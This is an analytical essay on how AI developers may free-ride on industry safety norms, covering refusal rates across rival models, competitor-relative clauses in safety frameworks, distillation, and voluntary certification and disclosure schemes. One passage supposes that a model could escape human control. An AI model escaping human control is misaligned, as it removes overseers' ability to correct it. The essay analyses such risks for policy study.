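Whether a comparable model exists depends partly on timing. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, and about as capable at cyber tasks as an Anthropic model released four months earlier. When a leading model gains a dangerous ability, its developer's refusals may therefore keep people from using that ability for some months, giving software companies time to fix flaws and governments time to prepare.

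Tech Against Terrorism ran equivalent web searches and graded how the models' answers differed from the results, to test the claim, sometimes made, that people could find the same information on the internet. Of the 27 models, 15 gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond what was publicly available online. According to the article, a model can also encourage someone over a long conversation, which a search engine does not do.

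A lax model may also refuse part of the time. In the earlier example, five models refused 99 percent of the time and the sixth 40 percent. If one of the careful developers also lowered its rate to 40 percent, the chance of stopping a persistent person would fall from 38 to 15 percent, assuming the models' refusals were independent. But if the two lax models answered exactly the same requests, the chance could stay at 40 percent, and the developer would be right that its change made no difference to that person. A developer would need to know how far the models' refusals overlap before claiming that others already supply the answer.

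The premise that people will switch is also doubtful. Williams and colleagues note that bad actors may not know which model is riskiest and may use a better-known one instead. An open-weight model can require expensive hardware and technical skill. Some people will give up, especially if they acted on impulse.

Adding a second model can increase the harm even when everyone knows about the first, because two models with different strengths may be more useful together than either is alone. Accidents, by contrast, depend on how many people use a poorly guarded model. If two chatbots each give dangerous medical advice to one user in 10,000, the second harms some of its users whether or not the first exists. Williams and colleagues also consider the chance that a model escapes human control. If each of two models carries a 1 percent chance, the chance that at least one escapes is close to 2 percent.

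The last premise leaves out the other effects of refusing. A developer that refuses shows regulators that refusal is feasible, and it helps maintain the expectation that makes a lax rival look bad. The law may also reject the excuse that the harm would have happened anyway. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause disease. Each mine's owner could truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some places would hold every owner liable. Similarly, if two developers answer a dangerous request, each can say that the other's answer would have been enough to cause the harm, even though together they could have prevented it.

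The argument is strongest when an equally capable model is free to download, answers the same requests and is well known to the people who would misuse it. A developer that keeps refusing then may lose customers and prevent little misuse. Williams and colleagues accept that scaling back safeguards can seem reasonable in such a case, but doubt that companies can recognize one.

### Safety frameworks that depend on rivals

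Several companies have written a version of this argument into their safety frameworks as a competitor-relative clause, which lets a developer relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model with weaker ones. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 organizations that had published frameworks by October 2025 referred to the idea, explicitly or implicitly. The table describes the versions then in force.

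| Company | What the company compared or waited for | What it could then do |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | A rival passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | Lower its own safeguards, while acknowledging the overall risk and urging the U.S. government to regulate |
| **OpenAI** | A rival releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards | Adjust its own, if this adds no meaningful risk, it announces the change and it stays more protective than the rival |
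| **Google DeepMind** | Its model is no more capable than public models with weaker security | Adjust the level of security it recommends |
| **Meta** | Whether a catastrophe would be impossible without this particular model | Treat the model as below its critical threshold if not |
| **Microsoft** | How much a model adds to tools already available, including open-weight models | Take this into account when rating the model's danger |
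| **Amazon** | How much a model adds to public research and existing tools, which may include other models | Take this into account when deciding whether it has crossed a threshold |

The clauses grew broader. In 2023, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. It adopted the broader clause in October 2024. OpenAI had no such clause in its first framework and added one in April 2025.

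OpenAI and Anthropic promised to be open about using their clauses. Comparisons like Meta's, Microsoft's and Amazon's are harder for outsiders to notice because they affect whether a model counts as dangerous. A company need not announce that it has lowered its safeguards if, by its own measure, the model never required them.

To use a clause properly, a company must establish that the rival's model is as dangerous as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own would add no meaningful risk. Williams and colleagues find each of these difficult to establish. Anthropic was unsure in 2025 whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, and companies know less about rivals' models than about their own. Companies also keep some safeguards secret, so a well-guarded model can look poorly guarded from outside. Commercial pressure also gives a company a reason to believe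 that its rival is careless.

Mistakes of this kind can spread. If a careful developer lowers its safeguards because it misjudged a rival, a third company can point to that lower level. Even without mistakes, the least responsible company can set the standard for everyone else. OpenAI's promise to stay above its rival limits how far its safeguards can drop, but only slightly if the rival is very lax. In the earlier example, a company could go from refusing 99 percent of the time to 45 percent and still be more protective than one at 40 percent. If all six developers refused only 40 percent of the time, and their refusals were independent, a person who tried all six would be stopped less than 1 percent of the time.

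The decline can also be gradual. Suppose six companies each consider a 5 percent increase in total risk too small to be meaningful, and each makes two such increases over several years. Total risk then rises by about 80 percent, although no single decision looked important. The clauses that Williams and colleagues quote describe when companies may lower their safeguards, but not when they must restore them if rivals improve.

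These clauses reduce what a careful company loses when others don't reciprocate, one of the factors that Askell and colleagues expected to favor cooperation. They might also deter a large rival, which would gain little from relaxing its safeguards if everyone else promptly did the same. But a small developer that publishes an open-weight model may not care how OpenAI responds, and it could still trigger the clause.

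A company that openly uses its clause is not free-riding on people who read the announcement, but it may be free-riding on those who didn't, such as a parent who assumes the company's chatbot still refuses what it used to.

### Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral pause

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The competitor-relative clause of 2024 weakened that commitment by allowing Anthropic to lower the safeguards it required. On February 24, 2026, the company dropped the unilateral commitment.

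Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) presents the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

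Anthropic gave other reasons too. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened its case for asking others to act. Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company alone, and Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND that described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

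Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what other developers do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It still promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, including classifiers, whatever its rivals do, so the change did not directly affect the best-known refusals. Anthropic also introduced nonbinding public safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

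Three commitments in the new policy depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has a clear lead in highly capable models, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes the lead is significant. If all competitors with such models can make a strong case that they have contained the risk, Anthropic will match or exceed their safety, delaying if necessary. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could also afford, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but won't necessarily delay.

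The second commitment requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so it has the same weakness as the six models in the earlier example. If there are five competitors, and Anthropic has an independent 80 percent chance of being satisfied with each, it has only a 33 percent chance of being satisfied with all of them. In a close race with even one lax competitor, neither commitment to delay applies.

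Anthropic's reasoning also rests on a prediction that if a responsible developer pauses, careless ones will take over. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened. The prediction is plausible if rivals are close behind and would ignore the pause, but less plausible if a pause by a leading company would persuade governments to act or shame other companies into slowing down. Any developer that considers itself more responsible than its rivals can use the same reasoning, so the reasoning alone cannot show which company ought to keep going.

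The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. If that view spreads, companies that keep their promises will lose trust because Anthropic changed its own. In July, the Future of Life Institute recommended that Anthropic reverse part of its policy change. By then, Anthropic had revised the policy three more times, most recently on May 26.

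### Models trained on a rival's answers

A developer can save money by training its model on the answers of a rival's model, a method called distillation. Whether the new model inherits the rival's refusals depends largely on which answers it is trained on. It is likely to inherit them if the answers include many refusals, but if most are solutions to programming and mathematics problems, it may learn the skills without much of the caution.

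A model copied from a rival's answers cannot inherit safeguards that sit outside the rival's model. Classifiers that screen conversations and staff who investigate suspicious accounts are part of the rival's service, and their only effect on the copied answers is that some are missing. Even a faithful copy may therefore be less well guarded than the original.

A developer that copies a rival's abilities is free-riding in the everyday sense, because it benefits from research someone else paid for, and it may also be breaking the rival's terms of use. It free-rides on a refusal norm only if people trust its model to refuse as others do and the model refuses less. This could easily happen, since a model that has learned a famous chatbot's tone and style may seem equally cautious to someone who never asks it anything dangerous.

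If a copy refuses as reliably as the original, its developer has spent less on those refusals, but users get the same protection and the norm remains just as believable. Careful developers might even want rivals to copy their refusals, but nothing else. Anthropic had a further reason to worry about copying when its models became dangerous enough to need stronger protection. In October 2024, it removed protection against distillation from the requirements for its less capable models, but said that distillation remained a concern for more capable ones.

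Researchers could look for inherited refusals by giving several models the same borderline requests. If a copy refuses the same ones as the original far more often than unrelated models do, it has probably inherited the original's judgment, including its mistakes. Widespread copying would then make refusals overlap more. Someone refused by one model would have less to gain from trying the others, but a request that one model accepted would be more likely to be accepted by all of them.

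## Why weak performers join voluntary safety schemes

A developer can benefit from a refusal norm without joining anything, but pledges and certificates cover only companies that choose to take part. Those companies may be more or less careful than the rest of the industry. The best evidence comes from American chemical plants in the 1990s and websites in the 2000s. In both cases, members of a well-known scheme performed worse on average than companies outside it.

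This result can come from adverse selection, in which a scheme attracts mainly the companies with the most to hide, or from moral hazard, in which members take less care after joining. Suppose that a scheme's future members emit 120 tons of pollution each and other plants emit 100. If every plant then cuts its emissions by a quarter, members end up at 90 tons and the others at 75. The scheme attracted dirtier plants, but they improved at the same rate as the rest. Now suppose that all plants start at 100 tons, and that members cut to 90 while the others cut to 75. The final figures are the same, but this time the gap arose because members made less effort after joining.

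To distinguish adverse selection from slackening after joining, researchers need to compare members' conduct before and after they joined with that of similar companies that stayed out. Even then, adverse selection can look like slackening, because dirty plants may be harder to clean up. The distinction matters because stricter admission would help against adverse selection but would do little about members that relax later.

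### The decision to join

A developer has reason to join a scheme when the trust it gains outweighs the burden of joining. The table uses invented units and assumes that outsiders already know a little about each developer. Under strict checks, the lax developer has to do the safety work that the label implies, and outsiders trust the label more.

| | Trust without the label | Trust with the label | Fee | Extra safety work | Net gain |
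|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Careful developer, no checks** | 55 | 60 | 10 | 0 | −5 |
| **Lax developer, no checks** | 20 | 60 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| **Careful developer, strict checks** | 55 | 75 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| **Lax developer, strict checks** | 20 | 75 | 10 | 50 | −5 |

Without checks, only the lax developer joins. If outsiders notice this, trust in the label falls from 60 toward 20, and the careful developer has even less reason to join. If outsiders knew nothing about either company, both would gain the same trust from joining, but a careful developer that meant to keep its promises would also have to pay to keep them.

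*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes further reasons for a weak performer to join. After an accident, a member can argue in court that it followed accepted practice and was not negligent. This defence is most useful to the companies most likely to have accidents. Weak performers also have the most to learn from other members.

Some strong performers join too. King and Lenox give the example of DuPont, which was so large that it suffered much of the harm from the chemical industry's bad reputation. Such a company may gain from improving that reputation even if others free-ride on its efforts.

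### The chemical industry's program

The U.S. chemical industry started the Responsible Care safety program after the Bhopal disaster. Public trust in the industry was very low, and the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of it fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. The industry's own polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished individual companies from the industry as a whole.

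The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body, adopted the Responsible Care program in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices in areas such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning. The codes required companies to have certain procedures but did not specify what results to achieve. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. A company could comply by redesigning its production process or, as King and Lenox point out, by using less paper in its offices.

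Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the report. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

### Who took part, and what they did next

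King and Lenox could study Responsible Care closely because federal law had required plants to report their toxic emissions since 1987, whether or not they took part in the program. They collected reports for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. Of these companies, 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted emissions by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected from a plant with as many employees in the same narrow line of business.

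Participants tended to be large, well known and focused on chemicals. They also tended to pollute more than similar companies and to work in dirtier parts of the industry. This fits adverse selection, but most of the 1990 participants probably hadn't joined for the program's sake, because they were already members of the trade association when its members ratified the program. Companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 are a better test. They also polluted more than companies in the same line of business that stayed out, although the difference was smaller. King and Lenox found no sign that clean companies were leaving to avoid association with dirty ones.

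After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members relative to their line of business. The gap was small, about 6 percent of a standard deviation a year. In absolute terms, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after the program began, while members' rose by about 2. King and Lenox suggest the program may have helped non-members more than members by drawing critics' attention to the companies outside it.

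The evidence that members slackened was weaker when King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time. This method removes lasting differences between companies, but it can detect the program's effect only through the few that joined or left after 1990. The estimate still pointed to slower improvement but was no longer statistically significant. King and Lenox were therefore more confident that the program had not sped up members' improvement than that it had slowed it. They also acknowledged that members might have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies did, which would make them look dirtier by comparison.

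In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to separate the program's effect from existing differences between companies that joined and those that didn't. They used the fact that a company joins as a whole, while each of its plants pollutes separately. For example, local pressure in New Jersey might give Dow Chemical a reason to clean up a plant there, which would make the program's requirements cheaper for Dow to meet. If Dow then joined, its plant in Louisiana would become a member's plant for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. They could therefore compare such plants with similar plants whose owners had not joined. For companies with a single plant, they used other predictors of membership, such as whether the company had belonged to the trade association before the program existed.

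In an early version of the study, covering 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, members' plants did not on average reduce their pollution per employee compared with similar plants outside the program. In several versions of the analysis, their toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee was 7 to 9 percent higher. The average plant was cutting this kind of pollution by 6 percent a year, so joining offset more than a year of these cuts. The final version, published in 2013 and covering 3,278 plants, estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent and pollution relative to a plant's size by 15.1 percent.

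These results are the strongest evidence of moral hazard in the program. The early version also supports adverse selection, because comparing its estimates with simpler ones suggested that companies that found pollution hard to cut were more likely to join. The method assumes that a cleaner process at one plant does not spread to the owner's other plants. Such spread would probably make the program look better than it was, so it is unlikely to explain the increase. Members may have polluted more because managers relaxed once membership protected them from criticism, as King and Lenox had proposed, but neither study observed managers' reasons.

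### What certification changed

In 2002, the trade association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, decided to require outside certification. The requirement took effect in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits. In a preliminary draft, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) explain that the program had been losing its value as a label. By 2002, laws and regulations covered 75 percent of its original activities, up from 13 percent in 1988, so outsiders could no longer learn much about a company from its membership.

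Independent auditors now visited each member's headquarters and plants, and companies had to renew their certificates every three years. But the auditors certified that a company had a management system for setting environmental goals and checking progress toward them, not that its emissions were below any particular level.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It compared the change in members' emissions after certification began with the change at plants outside the program, and found no statistically discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents. Neither result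 rules out a small benefit, but both suggest that adding an auditor achieves little if the auditor checks only procedures.

Andrew King was more hopeful in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* He wrote that the industry resisted his findings at first but later changed the program's leadership, introduced outside verification and designed a way to discipline members. He also cited newer research suggesting that participants had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. That research appeared in 2005, the year certification took effect, so it could not have measured the effects of certification.

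Not all voluntary programs in other industries attracted weak performers. In a 2003 comparison of four trade-association programs, covering more than 4,000 American companies, Lenox and Nash found that dirtier companies tended to join at least one program, while cleaner companies tended to join another. The programs that did not disproportionately attract dirtier companies had a history of expelling members that broke the rules. Because the study compared only four programs, something other than expulsions could explain the difference.

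### A privacy seal for untrustworthy websites

TRUSTe, a San Francisco company, sold websites a seal to show that they respected visitors' privacy. Microsoft and eBay used it. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), Edelman tested whether sites with the seal deserved more trust than sites without it.

He used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose automated programs visited websites and recorded what happened. The programs gave each site a new email address and counted the messages that followed. They also installed any software the site offered and scanned it for spyware. Edelman compared the results with TRUSTe's membership list for about half a million popular sites:

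| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With a TRUSTe seal** | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| **Without a TRUSTe seal** | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

A seal should raise a visitor's trust only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In these data, about 0.17 percent of trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 0.38 percent of untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew this would have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

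Sites with the seal were still more likely to fail SiteAdvisor's tests when Edelman controlled for site popularity, and when he looked only at sites with software downloads or sign-up forms. Such sites have more ways to fail the tests and may also be more likely to buy a seal, which could have explained the link.

Edelman attributes this to TRUSTe doing too little checking. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of their own practices, and the sites it certified paid it. It had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years. TRUSTe said that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change anything.

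BBBOnLine's rival privacy seal required a more detailed evaluation and membership of a local branch of the Better Business Bureau. Only 3 of the 287 sites with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with about 7 expected at the rate for other sites. That difference is small enough to be due to chance. The seal therefore seems to have avoided adverse selection, but the data don't show that it identified unusually good sites. The program later closed to new applicants, apparently because so few sites wanted the seal.

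A worthless seal ought to disappear once visitors learn to ignore it. Edelman suggests that some visitors learn slowly and judge a seal by the sites that carried it in the past. Early members with good reputations then make the seal valuable to less trustworthy sites that join later. TRUSTe's history fits this account. Trustworthy companies founded it, partly to head off government regulation of online privacy. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later tests, compared with 1.8 percent of 1,467 members two years later and 3.4 percent of 1,554 members in January 2006. (These figures come from TRUSTe's membership lists, not just the popular sites, which is probably why the last one is below 5.4 percent.)

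However, Edelman had no record of how sites behaved before they joined. He assumed that sites that were untrustworthy when SiteAdvisor tested them had always been untrustworthy. If some sites got worse after getting the seal, moral hazard would explain part of what he attributed to adverse selection.

TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of the study. It argued that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and tended to rate sites too harshly. It also said that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. Edelman had named four untrustworthy sites on TRUSTe's list. According to TRUSTe, two had since left the program and a third had never been certified and was listed by mistake. The fourth still had its seal.

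TRUSTe had a point about how the sites were measured. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, acknowledged that a site could send people hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. But he argued that visitors took the seal as a sign of good conduct in general. If so, the sites benefited from trust that the seal's rules did not justify, much as an AI developer benefits when customers assume that a certificate requires more testing than it does.

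TRUSTe's defense of its checks looked weaker after the U.S. Federal Trade Commission (2015) alleged that between 2006 and 2013 the company had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised to carry out. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 without admitting wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014).

### Would lax AI developers join first?

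*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) cites TRUSTe as a warning to anyone planning to certify AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks such as buying goods online. The paper suggests overseeing certifiers and requiring them to disclose how they work. Agent certification could repeat TRUSTe's history fairly closely, because very many agents could apply and few customers would know anything about most of them.

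Pledges among leading developers differ more from these cases. Signing one places little burden on a company, and refusing attracts attention, so careful and lax companies may both sign. That would produce pooling without much adverse selection. Outsiders would learn almost nothing about a company from the label, but members would be no worse than the companies that stayed out.

The small number of leading developers should also help. King and Lenox observe that self-regulation worked better among American nuclear operators than among the more numerous chemical companies. But the nuclear operators also faced less competition, and a government regulator could punish violators. American AI developers compete fiercely, and the White House accord has no penalties.

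Having well-known members does less to keep weak performers out of a scheme than one might expect. Well-known chemical companies were more likely than obscure ones to join Responsible Care, and the program still had more than its share of heavy polluters. A famous AI developer still has its own reputation to lose, so it gains less from a shared label than an unknown company would. By this reasoning, adverse selection should be worst in schemes that are open to small developers and do little checking.

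This pattern would be hard to detect among AI developers, because they have no public register like the one for toxic emissions, with comparable figures for members and non-members from before and after a scheme began. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. Edelman's method is easier to copy, since SiteAdvisor tested websites without their cooperation. Researchers can also test public models, whether or not their developers have signed a pledge. These tests cannot measure how well a company guards its model weights. But if researchers repeated them before and after a pledge, they could show whether signers started with weaker refusals and whether those refusals then improved more slowly than other developers' did.

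Early signers of the 2023 White House commitments scored higher on them than later signers, which is consistent with adverse selection. Edelman's account predicts that reputable founders join first and weaker companies follow to benefit from the founders' good name. Delmas and Montes-Sancho, in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, found a similar pattern in a voluntary climate program, where early joiners were more likely to take real action and late joiners were more likely to cooperate only symbolically.

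Comparing early signers with late ones cannot tell us whether there is adverse selection, though. That would require comparing members with companies that never joined, and the AI scores cover only signers.

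## Disclosure of each developer's own conduct

American chemical plants had to report their toxic emissions whether or not their owners took part in Responsible Care, and King and Lenox used those reports to show that participants polluted more. AI developers still decide most of what they publish about safety. According to a well-known argument in economics, this freedom should help lax developers little, because careful developers will choose to publish and customers will suspect any that don't.

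### Why silence should expose a lax developer

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. If four developers have care levels of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, customers who cannot tell them apart value each at the average of 0.5. The most careful developer can raise its value to 0.8 by publishing proof of its care, so it does. The three silent developers now average 0.4, which gives the one at 0.6 even more reason to publish. After that, the last two average 0.3, so the developer at 0.4 publishes too. The least careful developer gains nothing by publishing, but customers can now infer its level of care from its silence. Economists call this process unravelling. If it ran to the end, no developer could free-ride on a shared label, because customers could judge each developer without it.

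The argument has four premises:

1. Disclosure costs little.
2. Customers can check whether what a developer publishes is true.
3. Customers notice when a developer publishes nothing, and they think less of it.
4. Customers know what the developer could have published.

The six developers discussed earlier, five with care of 0.8 and one with 0.2, show how much depends on the first premise. Outsiders who pool them value each at 0.7, so a careful developer that proves its care alone gains 0.10. If disclosure costs more than that, it stays silent and the pooling continues. But the gain grows as others publish, provided that customers know five of the six are careful:

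| Careful developers already publishing | Value of each silent developer | Gain to the next careful developer that publishes |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| **1** | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| **2** | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| **3** | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| **4** | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Suppose disclosure costs 0.20. A developer that goes first gains only 0.10, so nobody goes first. But if the other four careful developers already publish, the fifth loses 0.30 by staying silent, so it is better off publishing too. At any cost between 0.10 and 0.30, it is stable for all five to publish and also for all five to stay silent, so an industry can remain silent because it started that way. Near the bottom of that range, a few developers may be enough to change this. At a cost of 0.13, if two developers were willing to publish at a loss, the other three would have a reason to follow.

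A legal duty to disclose would make every developer disclose at once, but it would not necessarily raise the careful developers' income. At a cost of 0.20, each would net 0.28, compared with 0.38 when outsiders judged all six developers as a group. Customers would benefit, because a hospital, for example, could see which model to keep away from patient records. The duty would also remove the incentive to become less careful. A careful developer that cuts its care to 0.2 nets 0.58 if outsiders judge all six as a group, but it would lose 0.02 if it had to publish the change. If all six became lax without a duty, each would net only 0.18. A careful developer that looks only at this year's income might therefore oppose a disclosure law, while one that expects its rivals to become lax should support it.

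### What happened when restaurants had to post their grades

In 1998, Los Angeles County began to require restaurants to display their hygiene grades in the window. The county already inspected and graded restaurants, so the main change was that diners could see the grades. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose and that diners began to respond to differences in hygiene. Revenue rose by 5.7 percent at restaurants with an A and by 0.7 percent at those with a B, and fell by 1 percent at those with a C. The share of restaurants with an A grew from 58 percent at the start to 83 percent by 2003.

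Jin and Leslie also found that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20 percent, but this result has not held up well. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) reanalyzed it with more data and pointed out that a very large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grade cards arrived. Admissions then fell by similar amounts in neighboring counties that had not changed their grading. The evidence that posted grades changed restaurants' scores and revenue is therefore better than the evidence that they made diners healthier.

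The same two economists later used the grade cards to look for free-riding within restaurant chains. Before 1998, chain restaurants were cleaner on average than independent ones, but a chain's franchised outlets tended to be dirtier than the outlets it owned. A chain that owns an outlet bears the whole loss when a dirty kitchen damages its name, while a franchisee shares that loss with every other outlet. Both kinds of outlet had the same name, and keeping a kitchen clean should have cost about the same in each, so the economists attributed the gap to free-riding by franchisees. The gap disappeared once each outlet had to post its own grade.

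This is unusually direct evidence that disclosure can stop free-riding on a shared name, but it comes from a setting where disclosure works well. An inspector can find most of a kitchen's problems in one visit, every restaurant gets a grade on the same scale, and diners read the card just before deciding whether to go in.

Voluntary grades worked less well in Maricopa County, Arizona, which introduced them in 2011. Bederson, Jin and colleagues found in *Incomplete Disclosure* that restaurants agreed to post their grades online after only 58 percent of inspections. Restaurants with worse results were generally less likely to post, as the unravelling argument predicts. But among restaurants with an A, the best were less likely to post than the weaker ones. Bederson and colleagues think the best restaurants withheld their grades to show that they had no need to prove themselves, while weaker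 A restaurants and good B restaurants posted theirs to stand out. Diners who assumed the worst about every restaurant without a posted grade would therefore have avoided some of the cleanest in the county.

### How far AI developers fit the argument

Much of what AI developers keep to themselves seems easy to publish. Since 2023, Stanford University researchers have scored developers on 100 indicators of openness for the Foundation Model Transparency Index. For the second edition, they asked companies to report on their own models, and the companies released new information on an average of 16 indicators each, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index after 6 months* (2024). The companies could have published this information earlier but did so only when the researchers asked for it and were about to publish a score. That suggests the main obstacle was the one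 described in the third premise, since few customers had noticed that anything was missing.

Disclosing other information is risky for the developer. A description of a training method can help a rival, details about how a company guards its model weights can help a thief, and a frank account of a known danger can be used as evidence in court.

Developers seem to disclose more when their customers ask questions. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) shows that companies selling mainly to businesses were considerably more open than the rest. On what goes into building a model, such as data and computing power, the four business suppliers earned about five times as many points as the nine other companies. A bank can refuse to sign a contract until it gets an answer, but people using a chatbot app generally don't. Business suppliers may also have less to hide, and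 four companies are too few to separate the two explanations.

Whether an AI developer submits a report on itself is a poor guide to whether it is lax. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the 13 companies in the 2025 edition. Seven submitted their own reports, and the Stanford team had to prepare reports for the other six: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. In the Future of Life Institute's index seven months later, one of those six received the highest grade and three received the lowest, all failing, so a customer who treated non-submission as a bad sign would have grouped the best-graded developer with the worst. Anthropic publishes a great deal elsewhere, so its failure to submit a report may mean very little.

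The fourth premise fails most often for the public, because people who have never heard of a test can't notice that its results are missing. A list of indicators helps even when companies score badly on it, because journalists and buyers can use it to work out what to ask for.

### Two indices and their trends

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025) reports that companies were most secretive about their training data, their computing power and how people use their models after release. The average fell partly because the 2025 edition changed the indicators, which made the test harder, and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Individual companies' scores also changed a lot, with Meta's dropping from 60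 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

The 13 companies fell into three groups, with scores of around 75, 35 and 15 (Stanford, 2025). IBM came first with 95, while xAI and Midjourney came last with 14. The five companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum scored in the middle. Xiong and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but see little reward for a high one. If so, the index pushes developers toward the average but not much further, a weaker pressure than unravelling would produce.

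A company can also be open without being careful, since it could score well on openness by describing in full how little testing it does. The panel for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* grades information sharing separately from safety work. Judging by its July 2026 grades, companies are apparently more willing to describe their safety work than to do the hardest parts of it. None of the nine companies failed on information sharing, and Anthropic got a B+. On existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, six failed and none scored above a D+ (Future of Life Institute).

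The top grade in the Future of Life Institute's AI safety assessments rose only from a C to a C+ between December 2024 and July 2026. In December 2024, Anthropic led with a C and the five other companies got a D+ or lower (IEEE Spectrum, quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*). A year later, Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place with a C+ (Los Angeles Times, on Magzter). In July 2026, Anthropic kept its C+ while OpenAI fell to a C. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh (Future of Life Institute).

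Letter grades hide some differences between developers and exaggerate others. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the underlying scores as 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind. A C+ starts at 2.3 and a C at 2.0, so a buyer who saw only the letters would treat OpenAI and Google DeepMind as equals, even though OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 and Google DeepMind reached a C by only 0.01.

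An index can still show changes that a label hides. The July panel found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). All four still had a published safety framework.

### Disclosure laws in California and the European Union

The 2023 White House commitments left most disclosure to the companies. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes some of that disclosure compulsory. Its strictest rules apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they make an important change to the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. When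 they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks and say how far outside evaluators took part. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

The law addresses two of the premises. The state's attorney general can sue a large developer that has no framework, so customers no longer have to notice that it is missing. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which should make published claims easier to believe even though no inspector routinely checks them. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days.

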